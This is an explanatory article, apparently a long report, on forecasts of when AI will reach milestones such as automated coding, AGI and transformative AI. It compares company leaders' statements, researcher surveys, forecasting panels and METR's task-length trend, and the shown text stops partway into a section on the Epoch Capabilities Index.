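# Short and medium AI timelines: forecasts of AGI in two to three years and of transformative AI in ten to forty

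## What the forecasts predict

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as doing the work of a skilled professional or transforming the economy. Governments use timelines to judge how urgently to prepare, investors use them to estimate what a data centre will earn, and researchers use them to choose projects that will finish in time to be useful.

Published timelines differ by decades. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites two forecasts near opposite ends of the range. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his middle estimate for the full automation of remote work. Part of that gap is real disagreement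 about the future, but the two men also forecast different events, and a single year poorly summarises what either of them believes.

### The milestones

The automated coder is the easiest of the common milestones to reach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, says in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that a leading AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could meet this test and still suffer badly from firing its engineers, as long as losing the AI would hurt it more.

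Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide which ideas to pursue, which experiments deserve scarce computing power, and what the results mean. Forecasters call this skill research taste. A superhuman AI researcher has both skills, to the point that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires the AI to be able to do all the company's coding on 5% of the company's computing power and, on a further 1%, to show as much research taste as the company would have if every human researcher there were as skilled as the best one. "Superhuman" slightly overstates this standard, since the AI only has to equal a staff made up entirely of top researchers.

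Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, including law, accounting and management. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term and forecasts a stricter milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system reaches this milestone if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

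Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Usage varies, but this definition is about effects, while the other three are about abilities. Ord uses the term for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals went wrong. His definition is partly about abilities, so his date might come before any change that an economist could measure.

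Most forecasters expect the milestones to arrive in order, from automated coder to transformative AI, but this order isn't logically necessary. AI that excelled at science but couldn't handle office politics might transform the world without ever counting as AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, followed the usual order in her forecasts for 2026, giving a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research, 5% to AI that outperforms top human experts, and 2.5% to AI that could sustain itself without people.

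Small changes of wording matter more as the forecast dates get closer. Cotra estimates that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median timeline by changing the definition. She distinguishes three thresholds for any line of work. AI is adequate when it can make some progress without humans, however badly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would. For software, this is the same threshold as the automated coder. AI reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed the work up, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer. Cotra defines full automation of AI research as a point slightly beyond parity, at which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%.

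This problem is worst for AGI. OpenAI has defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as a system that can efficiently acquire skills outside its training data. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that such differences would hardly matter if AI improved evenly, because a system would then meet all the definitions at about the same time. But AI has improved unevenly, so the definitions may be met at very different times. Serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. One commentator said that the model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, and Cotra replied that it did not.

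Survey forecasts can also differ by decades between milestones that sound nearly the same to most readers. The AI Futures Project reports that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

### Ability, use and economic change

AI being able to do a job, AI being widely used for that job, and the economy visibly changing as a result are separate events, so a forecast of the first is not a forecast of the last. Suppose that in 2029 an AI system can do everything an insurance claims handler does. Insurers would still have to connect it to their records, satisfy regulators and settle who pays for its mistakes, so it might not handle most claims until 2036. Even then, national output may barely change, because claims handling is a small part of the economy and because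 growth may depend on things that faster paperwork does not supply, such as new factories or completed drug trials.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic might replace all its staff with AI and only double the pace of its research, because every experiment would still have to wait for computing power. He thinks a tenfold or twentyfold speed-up is also possible, and that nobody knows which to expect.

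Cotra (2026), in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, puts this gap at the centre of the debate. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

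She describes three answers. On the fastest view, AI improves its own software until, within months, it far surpasses any human. It then develops technologies in months, weeks or even days that would have taken people centuries. On the second view, which specialists call slow, AI also has to automate the chip factories and power plants it depends on, and the machines that build them. That takes longer, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. The third answer is that nothing dramatic happens. Research goes modestly faster, or AI only prevents a stagnation that would otherwise have set in, and the richest economies keep growing at about 2% a year, or perhaps half a percentage point more.

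All three answers start from the same date for the same ability. So one person can expect AGI in 2029 and a transformed economy in 2046 without contradiction, and Cotra suspects, though she has no survey to support it, that many people who worry little about AI now hold a view like this. The view requires the strong claim that the economy would take about seventeen years to transform even with cheap, abundant, expert-level thinking. That is easier to accept for someone who believes that experiments, construction and regulation hold science back than for someone who believes the main constraint is skilled thought.

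Part of the apparent gap may also come from differences in how people define AGI. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder form of it. A weaker milestone comes earlier, so the wait between it and any transformation looks longer.

The third event is also hard to identify. Economists would look for it in growth figures. Some of the people who have studied the question longest think enormous changes might not show up clearly in economic statistics, so Cotra prefers to look at the pace of physical technology, and Toner prefers indicators such as energy use.

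### Medians, peaks and tails

A forecaster who acknowledges uncertainty spreads probability over many years. Forecasters usually summarize this probability distribution by its median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Many also give an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the milestone comes before the interval and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

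The median doesn't show how the probability is spread. In the following invented example, two people each make a forecast in December 2026 of when AGI will arrive.

| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 | 2046 | 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 3% | 15% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| Forecaster B | 25% | 38% | 50% | 65% | 80% |

A and B would both answer 2036 if asked for a single year. But B gives AGI within three years about eight times the probability that A does, and also gives a one-in-five chance that it will take more than forty years. A government that heard only "2036" could not tell whether the chance of AGI before 2030 was remote or one in four.

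The two would also update differently if 2029 ended without AGI. A had put almost no probability on AGI by then, so A's median would move by only a few months, into 2037. B had put a quarter of the total probability on it, so B's median would jump to 2045, assuming the rest is spread evenly within each period of the table.

B's most likely years are the next three, at about 8% each, although B's median is ten years away. Real forecasts often have this shape. If someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year it has not yet arrived, the chance that it comes in the first year is 10%, in the second 9% (10% of the remaining 90%), and in the third 8.1%. The first year is the most likely, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until the seventh. The median is later than the peak because the probability can extend decades into the future but not into the past.

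Forecasters also have reason to expect the yearly chance of AGI to fall, because the computing power and staff behind AI progress cannot keep growing at recent rates forever. BlueDot Impact (2025), which runs courses on AI safety, reports in an overview of the debate that many people therefore expect AGI either before 2030 or much later.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has a reputation for short timelines, but his distribution for AI that equals top human experts, which Ord reproduces, peaks in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord worries that most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean between three and five, and will call the forecaster wrong if such AI has not arrived by then. He also thinks that some public disagreements are smaller than they seem. For example, one person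 may say that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that ten to twenty years is more likely, and both would be right on Ord's own distribution.

Many forecasts are also conditional. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, gives its dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The dates assume that no treaty, law or agreement among companies deliberately slows development, so they are forecasts of what will actually happen only if such a slowdown is impossible.

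Converting a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown into an overall forecast requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how much it would reduce the chance of AGI by a given date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 38%, so the median moves past 2030. The adjustment is worth making because Wiblin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all said they want the world to be able to carry out a coordinated pause. Assuming no deliberate slowdown does not rule out other obstacles, and the project's December 2025 model already allowed for slower growth in chips, investment and staff.

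### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed as forecasts have shortened. Toner recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people with "short timelines" argued that very advanced AI might arrive within perhaps ten or twenty years. People with "long timelines" answered that they saw no evidence of it coming in the next thirty. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. By 2025, many on the "long" side expected human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

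A reader of Toner's post objected that the post described opinion only in technology circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The objection seems fair, and it limits how much anyone can infer from changes in opinion among people who follow AI closely.

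In current usage, a short timeline puts the milestone about two or three years away, and a medium timeline puts it about ten to forty years away. Some important forecasts fit neither label. According to the newsletter Multiplier, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. His median falls between the two ranges, though a quarter of his probability lies within the short one.

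On the short view, AI will match skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work by about 2028 or 2029, because its abilities are rising fast and it has begun to speed up its own development. On the medium view, AI will not transform the economy until sometime between about 2036 and 2066, because today's systems lack important abilities and because companies, factories and institutions change slowly.

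## What company leaders, surveyed researchers and forecasting panels say

AI company leaders give some of the earliest dates for AGI, and large groups of researchers and forecasters mostly give later ones. The table below lists the main forecasts circulating in late 2026. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The State of AI Report is an annual review of the field. Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and make forecasts. Cybernews, a news outlet, and AI Impacts, a research project, each surveyed AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

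| Who | Date stated | Milestone and definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| State of AI Report 2026 | 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
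| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes four set tests | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | General AI: four harder tests, one of them physical | Median October 2032 |
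| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AGI: at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists, 24% within two years, 19% in three to five |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2098 |
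| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Two of these entries are not really forecasts. OpenAI restated its date in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 but calls it a target, and a company can set a target that its own staff expect to miss. The State of AI Report does not define "AGI 2027", so nothing that happens in 2027 could prove the date right or wrong.

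### The company leaders

Hassabis has brought forward his forecast for AGI. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that it was two to three years away, down from three to five. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives these dates. Free Press Journal (2026) cautions that other outlets quote different earlier figures, so it is clear that he shortened his forecast but not by how much.

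His definition of AGI is demanding. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In April 2026 he also named several abilities AI still lacked, including dependable memory, consistent reasoning and continuous learning from new experience. His forecast therefore depends on researchers solving these problems within about three years.

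Clark's statement, which The Decoder reported in May 2026, is more informative than a forecast of a single year because it gives probabilities for two dates. It leaves about a 40% chance that AI will build its own successor after 2028 or never. The milestone covers only AI research, so AI might reach it while still doing poor work in law or accounting.

Free Press Journal gives a slightly different version of Amodei's statement, "within two to three years", which would run to January 2028. The statement is nearly two years old, and his view may have changed since. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) lists him among the forecasters whose dates moved later during 2025.

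Headlines about such forecasts usually leave out the probabilities. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in Defense One on 19 November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". "As soon as" refers to the earliest date that somebody takes seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast would support a similar headline, since his 80% interval begins in 2027, three years before his median.

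### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, 2,052 people replied, or about 10%. AI Impacts then excluded the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

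The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are instructed to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". So if a respondent thinks machines could do every task by 2040 but companies would take until 2070 to install them, the respondent should answer 2040.

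Respondents collectively gave even odds of reaching the milestone by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by about 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. The forecast wait fell from 45 years in the first survey to 18 in the latest.

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which the chance of a milestone will reach set levels, such as 50%, and asks others for the chance by set years (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The second form tends to produce later forecasts. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so a headline date of 2042 does not require any respondent to have answered "2042". If half the respondents were sure of 2030 and half were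 sure of 2080, the average curve would stay at 50% between those years, and the headline date would not reflect anyone's opinion.

AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the progress that company leaders now cite. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The 2023 and 2024 rounds suggest that the same researchers might give an earlier date today, but not how much earlier.

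The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies too. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks so because those companies now publish less at the venues it uses to find people to invite. The survey is therefore better evidence of what academics think than of what people think inside the companies whose leaders give the earliest dates.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked another group of its respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. The date for even odds was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task.

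This order is backwards. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at every occupation. Machines might even beat people at every occupation first, because people also do many tasks that belong to no occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the groups were otherwise similar, and a consistent view of the future could not produce both answers.

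Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same pattern in the 2023 answers and could not fully explain it. They note that the two sets of questions differ in more than the definition. The people asked about occupations first had to consider when machines could do several particular jobs, which may have made them think of the hardest cases. The people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured a surgeon actually losing a job, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Each of these differences could add some years, but they seem unlikely to add half a century.

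The gap between the "every task" and "every occupation" dates has narrowed from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. It is still much larger than the shift between the last two surveys, when a year of rapid AI progress brought the "every task" date forward by five years. Quoting 2042 as the opinion of AI researchers leaves out their answer to the occupation question, which is near the end of the century.

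One response is to combine the questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 survey this way and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends quoting both dates instead of a median, so that readers can see how uncertain the respondents are. This is more honest than quoting a single year, but combining two inconsistent answers doesn't show which one the respondents would keep if they saw both.

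Definitions also matter, especially words such as "every". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that "every task" is a very demanding standard, because it includes physical work and because a single difficult task can delay the milestone. LEAP's definition excludes mainly physical occupations but still requires AI to beat a highly skilled professional in every other one. Amodei spoke of "almost all" humans and "almost all" things. AI could meet his description years before it meets LEAP's if a few professions prove difficult.

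The Cybernews survey used the least demanding of these definitions and got the earliest answers from researchers. It polled 103 people online from 1 to 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% expected one in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

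About two thirds of these researchers said AGI already exists or will within five years. But 52.4% of all respondents said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both opinions. Someone who expects a breakthrough soon could hold both, but they are an odd combination for anyone who thinks AGI is already here. The survey is almost two years newer than AI Impacts' but far smaller. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. The difference between the two surveys probably reflects both progress since 2024 and the easier definition, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

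### Forecasting panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that surveys its members every month. Surveys usually question people only once, so LEAP makes it easier to see when opinion changes. The panel began with about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, and about 60 superforecasters. It also surveys the general public.

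The panel answered its AGI question in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Members estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median answer was 80%. Asked when this would happen if it did, the experts gave a median of 2050 and the superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

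The assumption makes the dates earlier than they would be without it. Someone who gave the median expert answer to both parts would think AGI 80% likely before 2100 and, if it came by then, 50% likely to come by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, some time after 2050. Most other entries in the table have no such condition, so comparing them directly with these dates slightly understates the disagreement.

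Panel medians also hide large differences among members. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the least optimistic quarter put it at 30% or less. People who disagree this much about one kind of ability are unlikely to agree about the whole range that AGI requires.

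In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader objected that the question had instead asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for events. A member might expect 23% of the panel to choose it and still think the scenario had almost no chance of coming true. If the reader is right about the wording, the 23% is a forecast of the panel's future opinion, not the probability of rapid progress.

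Metaculus avoids part of this problem by listing tests. A "weakly general" system must pass as human in a typed conversation with judges trying to spot the machine, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn an old video game from limited play. On 26 July 2026, the site's median forecast for such a system was August 2028, and its median for a harder version was October 2032. The harder version also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car when connected to suitable robotic equipment, so a system could automate every office job and still fail.

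Concrete tests make forecasts easier to judge, but they may not measure what people care about. The first date depends partly on whether anyone gives all four tests to one system. Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone and puts no money at stake, so its forecasters include both specialists and casual visitors. Its two dates are best read as forecasts of two different lists of achievements. They are four years apart, though both come from the same site and people have often cited both in public debate as the date of "AGI".

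### Whether company leaders are too interested to trust

Company leaders benefit when people believe AGI is close, because it helps them raise money, recruit researchers and get the attention of governments. A forecast of thirty years would make it hard to justify spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres now. Critics therefore treat the leaders' dates as advertising, or at least as the opinions of people with strong reasons to believe them.

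Some insiders partly agree. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, encouraged viewers of an interview series to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Neither said they had given a false date, but a speaker who wants to rouse an audience has a reason to stress the early end of a range.

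The usual reply is that company leaders see things that outsiders don't. They work with models before release, know how the next ones are training, and can watch AI change the work of their own researchers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects figures that show how large these changes are. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged. That same month, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

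Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, has also written that the alarm is "not a marketing stunt". In the same posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, the leaders' public statements may understate how soon they expect dangerous AI. But he is only one witness, and the leaders could be sincere and still be wrong.

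Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. They agreed that AI might eventually improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more, their jobs may bias their judgement, or people who already expect explosive growth may be more likely to join AI companies. Interviews at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations.

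Incentives alone don't explain the dates well. Hassabis had much the same reasons to promote AGI in December 2025, when he said five to ten years, as in October 2026, when he said two to three. Something else probably changed his mind, unless the pressure to compete for money and attention grew a lot in those ten months. Several forecasters who don't run AI companies also give dates not much later than his. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, and Ryan Greenblatt's, for fully automated AI research, is March 2031. These forecasters don't need to persuade investors to pay for a data centre, though they may have other motives, such as wanting the public to prepare, and they talk to many of the same people.

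Company leaders also have access to unreleased models, but companies usually release their models within months and now publish many of the figures that used to be private. A few months' head start could easily justify a forecast that is a few months earlier, but it could justify one twenty years earlier than LEAP's only if the leaders had already seen evidence that AI was about to accelerate its own development dramatically. Some leaders believe that it is, but outsiders should ask for the evidence rather than rely on the leaders' confidence. It seems reasonable to give leaders' forecasts some extra weight on what AI will do in the next year, and much less on whether it will match skilled people at everything by 2029.

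### Many forecasters, much the same evidence

AI researchers know the technology, but few of them have practised forecasting, and Grace and colleagues warn that expertise in AI does not make someone an expert forecaster. Superforecasters know more about forecasting than about AI, and most of them built their records on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. The medians of LEAP's two groups differ by only three years, even though their different backgrounds might lead them to make different mistakes. This agreement mildly supports using 2050 to summarise what careful people outside the companies think under a demanding definition, but it does not show how accurate either group has been.

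Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. FutureSearch compared well-known researchers' repeated forecasts of roughly the same milestone, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. From 2023 to 2025 most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025 several moved later, including the Metaculus community. Every forecaster who updated between January and April 2026 then moved earlier, which FutureSearch links to rapid progress at Anthropic. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil remain far apart even under this shared definition, so differing definitions can't explain all of the disagreement.

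When ten people shorten their forecasts after reading about the same model, their revisions are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and all ten people may have overreacted. FutureSearch also warns that forecasters who can predict which way they will next change their minds should make that change now. A crowd whose forecasts move later one year and earlier the next may be paying too much attention to the latest release.

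Long forecasts may also partly reflect habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an older study which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they made the prediction. AI Impacts' forecast of 2042, which was 18 years ahead, and LEAP's forecast of 2050, which was 24 years ahead, both fit this pattern. But the study had limited data, and AI Impacts' 2016 respondents gave a forecast 45 years ahead, so habit can't be the whole explanation.

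Opinion is still useful evidence about which possibilities deserve attention. Enough informed people with different employers expect AGI by the early 2030s, and enough others expect it around mid-century, that a government would be unwise either to dismiss the earlier date or to assume it. Counting the two groups can't show which is right, because both are interpreting much the same benchmark results, company figures and economic history.

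## Extending the trends in benchmarks and task length

Many forecasts of short timelines extend a past trend in AI performance. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Between March 2023 and September 2026, that length grew from a few minutes to about a working week. If it keeps growing at a similar rate, AI will manage year-long software tasks by about 2028. But the date depends heavily on which years the forecaster extrapolates from, and AI that can do such tasks might still not be AGI.

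### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people doing them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR asks them to work as fast as they can and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length.

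METR then gives each task to an AI model six times. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve showing the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it shows an 80% chance.

The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) implies that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be one hour. A smaller β would flatten the curve and widen the gap between the two horizons.

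The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to mean how long an AI system can work alone. When AI succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

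A model's results on tasks near its horizon are also uneven. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to a working week

The table shows 50% horizons for some leading models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

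| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
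| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The table's values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so they may be somewhat too high.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information on the results. The report said that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figure of a working week, or about 40 hours, is approximate because it comes from a press summary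 and the set of tasks has changed.

### Which doubling time to use

METR's data support several doubling times, depending mainly on the year in which the trend line starts.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days, about 7 months | Models since 2019, with the three earliest measured on the old tasks | 3.6 times |
| 131 days, about 4 months | Models since 2023, on the 2026 tasks | 7 times |
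| 89 days, about 3 months | Models since 2024, on the 2026 tasks | 17 times |
| About 3.6 months | The November 2026 update | 10 times |

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The newer set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the newer set is better overall but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

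The seven-month trend covers the most years, but most of them came before companies began training models to reason step by step. The 89-day trend covers only the period since progress sped up and is based on few models. A trend line that starts at a burst of progress will be steep whether or not the burst lasts. About four months seems the most reasonable single figure at the end of 2026, because it matches the data since 2023 and is close to the November estimate.

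### How far the date moves

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Reaching that from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon would take a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. The table measures time from the model's release in April 2026.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 20 months | December 2027 |
| 4 months | 28 months | August 2028 |
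| 7 months | 49 months | May 2030 |

The choice of trend alone moves the date by 29 months. All three dates assume that growth stays exponential and that the 16-hour starting point is right, though METR gave it only as a minimum.

If the starting point is instead GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in September 2026, 5.6 doublings remain, and the dates become January 2028, July 2028 and December 2029. The estimate that assumes four-month doublings barely changes, because the horizon grew at close to that rate between the two models.

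Among people who expect the exponential trend to continue, even large disagreements about how difficult the AGI milestone is lead to only modest disagreements about dates. If AI must handle ten-year projects instead of one-year projects to count as AGI, the required horizon is ten times longer, which takes 3.3 more doublings. That adds about 13 months on the four-month trend.

The trend might not stay exponential. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), writes that many people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. If AI can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough to finish a project lasting several weeks, it may need little extra skill for one lasting several months. A reader of Todd's essay replied that people don't learn this way, since junior programmers who deliver a feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead a million-line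 project. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity, and saw no sign of growth levelling off.

### A broader measure of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of work than METR's chart. Epoch AI computes it by combining 37 benchmarks into one score for each model. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, but a combined score can keep rising while some of its benchmarks remain hard.

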